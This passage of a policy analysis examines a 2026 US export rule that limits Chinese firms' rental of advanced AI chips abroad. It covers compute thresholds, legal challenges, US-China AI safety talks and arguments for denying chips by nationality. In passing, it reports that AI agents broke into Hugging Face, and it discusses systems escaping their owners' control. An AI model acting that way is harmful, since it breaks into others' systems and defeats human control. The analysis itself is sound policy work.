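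The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS thinks chips sent there are more likely to reach forbidden buyers. Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports each month what it shipped and to whom. Under this exemption, an American company can equip a data centre in Johor without waiting for the licence that a Malaysian company would need. BIS can add other countries, and warns that any country tolerating evasion could face import restrictions.

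Chinese companies could also design their own chips and have a foreign factory make them. The rule makes this harder by limiting how factories can show that an advanced chip falls outside the controls. It also affects some designers outside China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers, for example, cannot qualify for one of the two approved categories and face immediate disruption unless they are already in the other.

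### What 12,000,000 units can train

BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832.

The table uses National Law Review's figures and shows which chips fall below the performance limit for the more lenient review of sales to China. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) gives that limit as a TPP of 21,000. To qualify, chips must also meet a memory bandwidth limit.

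| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 | Below the January 2026 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | Yes, narrowly |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | No |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | No |

To convert the threshold into training compute, divide it by 16 bits:

12,000,000 / 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷, operations a second.

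Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40 percent of this speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, which gives

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is about a tenth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. A company that stayed just below the threshold would need more than two years to match GPT-4's training run, and today's leading models probably used many times as much compute. The threshold therefore rules out training a frontier model at one site in a reasonable time, unless the developer has much more efficient methods.

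The new threshold of about 750 H100s leaves plenty of room for other work, such as serving a finished model to many customers or testing new training methods. Scher notes that many of these methods need only a handful of chips. The threshold is less than half the 26,900,000 TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, that the Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import each year without a licence.

Renting 700 chips from each of ten data centres might not keep a company below the threshold, because BIS counts data centres together if they share work or balance their loads as one system, even if only a digital network connects them. Ten sites would probably count as one if they worked on the same training run, but might not if they answered different customers' questions. The threshold may also apply to several tenants combined. As WilmerHale describes the rule, it covers the total computing power that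 all covered companies receive at a site, so three Chinese startups with 300 H100s each could exceed the threshold together, although none comes close alone.

### Who needs a licence and who does not

The table applies the new control on data centres to some invented tenants.

| Tenant and use | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A Beijing company trains a chatbot on 1,000 H100s in Tokyo | Yes | Chinese headquarters, above the threshold |
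| Its London subsidiary does the same | Yes | Chinese ultimate parent |
| A London company with no Chinese owner trains the chatbot for the Beijing company | Yes | Indirect access counts |
| A Beijing company rents 700 H100s in a large Tokyo data centre | No | Below the threshold |
| A Beijing retailer uses 1,000 H100s only to recommend products | Probably not | Exempt if the supplier reports it to BIS |
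| A Beijing company rents 1,000 H100s in Virginia | No | The chips never left the United States |
| A Paris company trains a frontier model on 100,000 H100s in Tokyo | No | Headquarters outside the listed countries |

The Paris company can use any amount of computing power, and nobody has to check whether it tests its models, protects their weights or plans to publish them. The French company Mistral scored below all three Chinese developers in the AI Safety Index, but the rule would not stop it from renting 100,000 chips.

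"Nationality" here means where a company is headquartered, not anyone's citizenship. A Chinese engineer can rent as many chips as she likes for an independent company she founds in London, but an American can't do the same for one founded in Shanghai. Katten lists 24 countries besides Macau, including Haiti, Zimbabwe and North Korea. China is the only one with developers near the frontier. The others are listed because the United States has an arms embargo against them, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI.

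The Virginia example is odd, since the chips there are just as useful for training. The rule regulates exports and transfers within foreign countries, so National Law Review concludes that it does not reach data centres inside the United States. Other restrictions might reach them, since Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that BIS had already issued a policy statement under which Americans may need a licence to support AI training for users in China.

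The retailer's exemption is the only part of the data centre control that depends on what the tenant does. BIS thinks tools for ranking products or posts do not pose the same threat to national security as other AI systems. The exemption excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The exemption may not last. Katten found a statement in the rule's introduction that operators serving recommendation systems can continue for only 90 days without a licence.

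BIS could in principle use its case-by-case reviews to favour Chinese developers that do more safety work. But the threats it lists are better weapons, cyber-espionage, stolen algorithms and disinformation, all of which involve people using AI deliberately. The rule goes further than the 2022 controls in one respect, because BIS now openly wants to undermine the ability of these countries' companies to train advanced models at all.

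### Doubts about the law

A court might decide that BIS lacks the power to regulate rented computing. BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover providers of computing capacity, because they send the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale says that BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it this power, apparently because it thought the law had to change. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule.

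BIS also claims that its 2023 requirement already covered some renting. On its reading, a supplier has needed a licence since then if a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. This test depends on the share rather than the amount, so it could apply to the Beijing company with 700 H100s if those chips made up most of a small data centre. BIS encourages companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. National Law Review mocks the claim as retroactive, and Morrison Foerster call BIS's assertions about past data centres contestable. Companies in Malaysia and Singapore may have signed contracts that they thought were legal but that BIS considers illegal from the start.

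### Effects on Chinese computing power

The November rule is too recent to have had a measurable effect, but there is some evidence from four years of earlier controls. Chinese companies have responded to those controls by renting chips abroad, reportedly obtaining banned chips, and using more chips made in China.

Renting is the easiest of these to quantify. Singh reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If the rule ended all of this renting and Chinese companies found no replacement, they would lose that share of their capacity.

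Such a loss might delay Chinese models by only a few months. If a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of one to two years, as Astral Codex Ten estimates, losing a quarter of its compute would set a developer back about 1.5 to 3 months, and losing a third about 2 to 4. The effect could be smaller, because BIS may grant licences and some rentals fall below the threshold. It could be larger for a company that rents most of its compute, or if the rented chips are much better for training than the ones it owns.

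The evidence on smuggling is much weaker. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, of passing Nvidia chips to China. In November Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell in China. Even if he is right, this would not show that anyone smuggled the chips, because the companies could have rented them abroad, which many people believed was legal.

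A company that can rent chips legally in Malaysia has less reason to pay a smuggler, as National Law Review observes. If the November rule closes off renting, some of the demand may move to smuggling, which is harder to see than a rented cluster in a known building with an operator who keeps records. The licences for the five added countries are meant to counter smuggling, but they work only if somebody checks where the chips go after delivery. Critics of the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, already complain that his department has not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist.

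The controls have also given Chinese companies a reason to buy Huawei's chips. Singh reports that DeepSeek plans to train its next main model, V5, mostly on Huawei's Ascend 950 series in 2027. Other large Chinese companies still depend heavily on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, to train their main models. If V5 is nearly as good as its American contemporaries, the controls will have helped create a supplier that Washington cannot cut off. But China was trying to build its own chip industry before 2022, so some of this would have happened anyway.

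80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has a 16-fold advantage in AI computing power. The controls may contribute to it, but American companies also have far more money to spend on chips. Neither that advantage nor the seven-month American lead shows what the controls achieved, because nobody knows how far behind Chinese developers would be, if at all, had they been able to buy chips freely since 2022.

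### Effects on talks between Washington and Beijing

Critics of chip controls worry that denying China chips will make it unwilling to cooperate on AI safety. Talks in 2024 give them some support. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May for their governments' first talks devoted to AI. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The meeting produced no joint statement, and the two sides held no second round before President Biden left office. But in November 2024, with the chip controls still in force, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

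The controls have also led China to retaliate. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and a month later China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need. Both governments then shelved these measures as part of a trade truce, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

The two governments made more progress in 2026, when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that their earlier meetings produced an agreement to improve communication about AI risks, including a regular dialogue and the channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents.

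Washington loosened its policy on H200 sales in January, agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel in September, and restricted renting in November. The September agreement therefore shows that Beijing will discuss AI safety while the United States denies it the best chips, but not that Beijing will keep doing so when the controls get tighter.

The day after the November rule came out, China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead. Two days later, on the day the rule took effect, Trump and Xi held a friendly meeting in Shenzhen. Xi said the two countries should keep AI under human control, and the Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chips. Trump told other leaders at the summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules.

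Trump's behaviour suggests he thinks chip controls strain relations with China. American media reported that he had put off tougher limits on chips before the trip. When reporters asked about divisions in his administration over China, he said he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there".

Guo Shan, an economist at the consultancy Hutong Research, told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely. She blamed the scandal over Nvidia chips that allegedly reached China, and infighting in Washington that left Beijing unsure whom to talk to. The rule itself reflects this infighting. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, and a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations told The Next Web that he had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. A week earlier, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent,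 had publicly complained that Lutnick's department was too slow to restrict certain chips. Such confusion could damage the talks even if Beijing were willing to tolerate the controls.

Two rounds of diplomacy are too few to show how denying chips affects cooperation. The rounds took place under different presidents, the trade truce gave both governments a reason to be polite in 2026, and AI agents had broken into Hugging Face two months before the September agreement. That break-in may have made both governments more interested in an incident channel, whatever they thought about chips. Throughout the Cold War, a longer precedent, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union, and Washington still signed arms control treaties with Moscow.

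A warning channel is also an easy form of cooperation, because neither country has to slow down and each gains from learning about a runaway system early. China would have to give up much more under an agreement to limit training, especially while it is behind. The events of 2024 and 2026 don't show whether China would accept such an agreement, because neither government has offered one to the other.

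The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and existing data centres need their licences five weeks later. If Beijing retaliates over chips but still uses the incident channel, that will be better evidence that chip disputes can be kept separate from communication about incidents.

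## What each answer implies for denying chips by nationality

After President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, the forum user alesziegler, who is neither Chinese nor American, asked whether this was good or bad for humanity. alesziegler respected the judgment of many people who thought it was very bad, but couldn't make sense of their arguments. If a superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, it is hard to see why the chips would be safer with American companies.

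People who support denying China chips have different dangers in mind. The table lists each view of the danger, the policy it most directly supports, and what else would have to be true for that view to justify denial by nationality.

| View of the danger | Policy it best supports | What denial by nationality also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer is equally dangerous | Limits on everyone | The denied chips don't go to other frontier developers |
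| Some developers are more careful than others | Licences that depend on safety practice | Officials can't judge developers one by one |
| Outsiders can check some developers but not others | Chips in exchange for inspection | The rival would refuse inspectors at any price |
| The number of developers or the size of the lead matters | Fewer developers, or a lead that someone spends on safety | The leader's closest competitor is foreign |
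| It matters which government uses an obedient system | Denial to the worse government | Denial adds less risk of war than it removes risk of misuse |
| Dangerous AI is far off, or chips no longer limit it | Loose controls or none | Today's military and police uses are reason enough |

### If every developer is equally dangerous

Someone who thinks any superintelligence would kill everyone should want nobody to build one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty from MIRI on these lines. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute estimated for GPT-4. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored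 facility. At 40 percent of full speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the banned level.

These limits would apply equally in California and Hangzhou and are much stricter than the November rule. Under that rule, a Beijing company can rent about 750 H100s in Tokyo without a licence, enough to pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under six weeks.

The draft treaty also includes export controls, but they mainly target countries that refuse to join. China would lose access to chips if it stayed out, and so would France. MIRI's view therefore supports denying chips to a country because its government refuses to join, a decision the government can reverse.

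One objection is that controlling the world's supply of computing power could itself be dangerous, because whoever did so would necessarily have great power, as thedavidsj argues in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*. The draft treaty partly divides that power, since the United States and China would both sit on its governing council and could each check compliance by their own means. This gives the two countries more protection from each other than it gives everyone else from them.

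Scher and colleagues admit that there is no political will for their treaty yet, and propose building up to it in stages. In the meantime, someone who shares their fears might support denying China chips to partly slow AI development. If every chip that a frontier developer owns adds to the danger, denying chips to any such developer makes the world safer, so the same reasoning would support denying them to OpenAI.

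### Where the denied chips go

Denying chips by nationality slows frontier AI development only if it reduces the total number of chips that frontier developers have. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that chip supply can't grow fast enough to meet demand, so every chip exported to China is one fewer for American companies and their allies. CNAS offers this as a reason to restrict exports, but for someone who thinks American developers are just as dangerous, it is a reason to expect denial to achieve very little.

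Denying China chips could even increase the world's total computing power for AI. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January 2026 rule could allow exports of up to one million chips. IFP explained in an earlier analysis that Nvidia's older Hopper chips, including the H200, compete with its newer Blackwell chips for much of the same memory, circuits and packaging. If factories could make 70 Blackwell B200s in place of 100 H200s, the B200s together would have about 59 percent more computing power by BIS's measure of performance. Refusing to sell China the H200s would increase the total as long as factories could make at least 44 B200s in place of every 100 H200s.

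Supporters of denial can reply that it leaves the total supply of chips unchanged only while factories are full. If chipmakers expect fewer Chinese customers, they may build fewer factories, and supply in a few years will be lower than without denial. Some of the redirected chips would also go to hospitals and universities instead of frontier developers. Both points are reasonable, but new factories take years to build, and people who fear superintelligence often think it is only a few years away.

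A lower total might not delay the first dangerous system either, because an American company would probably build it. Suppose American companies have 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, as 80,000 Hours estimates, and denial shifts half of China's computing power to American companies. American computing power would then rise by 3 percent. If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, as Astral Codex Ten estimates, this would bring American progress forward by only five to ten days and set Chinese developers back by about four to seven months.

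If the first superintelligence kills everyone whoever builds it, as MIRI argues, slowing Chinese developers helps only if American developers stop. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If denying chips delayed that company by another four to seven months, it would extend the pause to 10 to 13 months. So someone who agrees with MIRI has good reason to support denial alongside an American halt, but little reason to support it without one.

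### If some developers are more careful than others

Someone who thinks careful developers are much less likely to lose control of their systems should want those developers to get the chips. Licences could depend on safety practice, and the AI Safety Index gives a rough idea of who would qualify. With a pass mark of 2.0, equivalent to a C, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have passed in summer 2026. Meta, xAI and Mistral would have failed along with the three Chinese companies, so a rule based on Chinese nationality would have denied chips to only half of the developers that failed. With a pass mark of 0.8, Zhipu and Alibaba would have qualified for chips, but xAI would not.

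The index grades companies mostly on their documents, and they would soon write better ones if their chips depended on the grade. A serious licence would therefore have to rely on tests and inspections, which are expensive. An official might use nationality as a cheaper substitute, since Chinese developers score about one grade lower on average. But a nationality rule gives Zhipu no reason to improve, because safety work would not get it more chips. And if a shortage of chips is one reason Chinese companies test so little, denying them chips could widen the gap in safety work.

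An export licence also can't affect a careless American company that buys its chips for a data centre in Virginia. Regulating that company would take a domestic law, such as the one Belfield (2024) proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Under that proposal, a company would have to follow safety rules before it could accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run. In time, these rules would include a risk assessment before training, protection against theft of the weights, audits of data centres and independent tests before release. Belfield thinks this is feasible because frontier training costs so much that regulators could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies.

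Some proposals for conditional export controls would base access on the chip's security rather than the developer's conduct. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would cut the number of H100s that firms in countries with a high risk of smuggling can import without a licence from 1,700 a year to 200. The limit would stay at 1,700 for chips with approved security features, such as a way to confirm their location or limit their use in large training runs. A careless developer could therefore buy as many secure chips as a careful one. The proposal also excludes China and Russia, because a determined government could probably defeat the features, so it would help enforce denial by nationality rather than replace it.

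The November rule abolished the licence exemption that this proposal was meant to amend, according to Holland & Knight. But BIS could still attach conditions to individual licences. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS has not said which factors will decide its case-by-case reviews of data centres, and suggests that companies raise this during the 60-day comment period. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that BIS, the exporter or an accredited auditor could check exported chips, though no system exists yet for accrediting such auditors. If BIS also asked how a tenant tests its models, a Chinese company would have a reason to test them better.

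### Chips in exchange for inspection

If Chinese developers are as careful as American ones but Washington can't verify this, the obvious remedy is to let inspectors into Chinese laboratories. The United States could offer advanced chips, which China wants, in exchange.

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would turn this into a general rule, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Careful companies in uncertified countries would still be denied chips, but their governments could change that by meeting the standard for certification. Enforcing the agreement against the United States could be difficult because American companies design the best chips. But those companies depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands, so other countries would have some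 power if they acted together.

Trading chips for inspection can be safer than denial, even though it gives the rival more computing power. In the earlier example, letting inspectors stop any developer that failed their test cut the risk of losing control from 25 percent to just under 7. Denial eliminates the risk if it prevents the developer from ever building the system, but the risk stays at 25 percent if denial only delays the developer. On these figures, denial is safer than the trade only if it has at least a 73 percent chance of preventing the system from ever being built.

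The trade works only if someone can stop a developer that fails to meet its terms, and the US government can't take back chips that Nvidia has already delivered to Hangzhou. It could instead allow exports in small batches, or rent out access to the chips without handing them over. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) recommends renting them to other countries from data centres in the United States or close allies. The data centres' operators could vet customers and watch for large training runs.

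AI Frontiers also suggests that the government could stop China from renting these chips. For someone whose main worry is verification, this would give up the plan's best feature, which is that American inspectors could watch a Chinese training run in Virginia and switch it off. Beijing might refuse to rent the chips because its best companies would depend on machines that a rival controlled. A site in a third country with inspectors from both governments might be easier to accept.

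It is also unclear how much Beijing would give up for chips. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) notes that China banned its firms from buying Nvidia products in September 2025, a month after Washington approved sales of the weaker H20. ITIF thinks the Chinese government would rather support its own chipmakers, even if their products are worse. Chinese AI companies seem much keener on American chips, since they have gone to some trouble to rent them abroad, but it is the government that would have to let the inspectors in.

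In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at President Biden's National Security Council, opposes any negotiation over chips. He thinks Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get American technology. At the 2024 talks, he writes, Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about export controls. He would instead tighten the controls, which he thinks could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. If China were falling further behind, he argues, it would want limits on American AI and would be more likely to keep its promises, for fear of how the United States might respond to cheating.

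McGuire would therefore offer China American restraint instead of chips. His plan requires a president willing to restrain American companies while they are far ahead, but Trump has opposed slowing down because the United States is ahead. McGuire's historical example also fits his plan poorly. He says nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow achieved nothing until the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that the two governments signed their first agreements nine months later. This suggests that a shared fright did more than pressure to make them cooperate. McGuire reasonably considers it irresponsible to wait for a similar fright over AI, but that doesn't mean pressure would work.

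### If the lead or the number of developers matters

People who want a longer lead or fewer frontier developers have a more direct reason to deny chips, but not necessarily to Chinese companies, because most of the leading developers are American. Closing xAI instead of DeepSeek would also give Beijing no reason to retaliate. If they were consistent, people with this view would want mergers or a common pace among American developers at least as much as export controls.

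Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, accept that export controls have slowed China down, but say the controls are "only postponing the inevitable" because China has plenty of skilled engineers and the United States can't keep it short of computing power forever. They recommend an agreement that each side can verify, probably by tracking how computing power is used. They also want Washington to reassure Beijing that it won't use AI to undermine the Communist Party's rule. Otherwise, they warn, China might cut corners on safety, bring forward plans to invade Taiwan or rapidly build an enormous data centre.

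A supporter of denial can agree that controls only delay Chinese progress, because a delay is enough to lengthen the American lead. Six extra months could be very valuable if American developers used them for safety work or diplomats used them to negotiate an agreement, but the November rule does not commit anyone to do either. The lead argument supports combining denial with a commitment to slow down at some stage, and the United States has adopted only the denial.

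### If it matters which government uses the system

The misuse argument supports denial even if there is no risk of misalignment. In the earlier example, two governments have a 40 and a 10 percent chance of misusing an obedient system. If every system obeys its owner, and denial reduces the more dangerous government's chance of getting one first from 30 to 20 percent, the total risk falls by three percentage points. That is worthwhile unless the hostility denial causes adds at least as much risk of war. But if nine out of ten systems escaped their owners' control, the benefit would be only 0.3 points, and denial would be worth very little friction with China.

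This argument also fits the November rule better than the safety arguments do. A company's headquarters location is a good guide to which government can force it to hand over its models, though not to how carefully it tests them. That is a reason to treat a Beijing company's London subsidiary as Chinese, even if its engineers are good.

The United States doesn't apply this argument consistently. Legal 500 reports that BIS reviews most chip shipments to the United Arab Emirates under a presumption of approval. The Emirates are hereditary monarchies where voters can't remove the rulers, so someone who fears autocrats with obedient AI should worry about them too. Treating the Emirates and China differently suggests that American chip policy is based more on rivalry than on autocracy. The policy might still be defensible, because a small state that depends on American chips and protection is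 easier to restrain than China.

Denial may eventually fail if it pushes China to make better chips of its own. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that it will, and that American leadership in AI would suffer. AI Frontiers replies that Huawei made an estimated 805,000 AI chips in 2025, too few to meet even Chinese demand. Selling American chips would also strengthen Chinese developers in the meantime, since they trained 100 of 103 recent models on American hardware. So the objection is more serious for someone who expects the decisive systems in ten years than for someone who expects them in two.

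### If superintelligence is far off or chips matter less

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) argues that strict chip controls made sense only if a short delay could decide who reached superintelligence first. Brookings thought that AI progress had plateaued and that they would mainly cost American companies sales in the world's largest chip market. The plateau claim looked wrong two months later, when testers saw what Anthropic's Mythos Preview could do.

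Even if progress had stalled, that alone would not be a reason for the United States to relax its controls. BIS introduced them because of military uses and surveillance, neither of which requires superintelligence. Brookings could reply that Chinese chips are already good enough for such work, and it points out that Zhipu built its GLM-5 model entirely on them. If the chips are good enough, denying China other chips would do little to prevent these uses. But that objection is about whether the controls work, and it doesn't depend on when superintelligence arrives.

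Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that chips will remain a reliable way to limit AI, whoever the controls target, because smugglers get around the controls and developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. Chatham House would combine export controls with limits on the computing power used for training, restrictions on the use of finished models, and checks on who rents computing power. In early 2026, BIS considered a rule a little like the training limits. According to Fudan University, the draft would have made licensing decisions depend on how much computing power a company wanted to buy, but BIS withdrew it before issuing it.

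The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* takes the opposite view of chips. The computing power needed for a frontier training run has grown by an average factor of 4.2 a year since 2018, so China would have to make very good chips in very large numbers to keep up.

Denying chips is better at preserving a lead over a rival than at keeping the rival from an ability that is dangerous in anyone's hands. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer with a sixteenth of the computing power it needed to reach some level would get there in about two and a half years without any more chips. Meanwhile, the leading developers would use the same methods on 4.2 times more computing power each year and would pull further ahead.

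Limits that apply to everyone have the same weakness. After three years of such progress, a training run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve as much as one of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP does now, which is more than GPT-4 used. Regulators would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year to keep permitted models from becoming more capable, and the limit would eventually cover ordinary computers. This is why MIRI's draft also bans research into better training methods, though Scher and colleagues expect the ban to be controversial.
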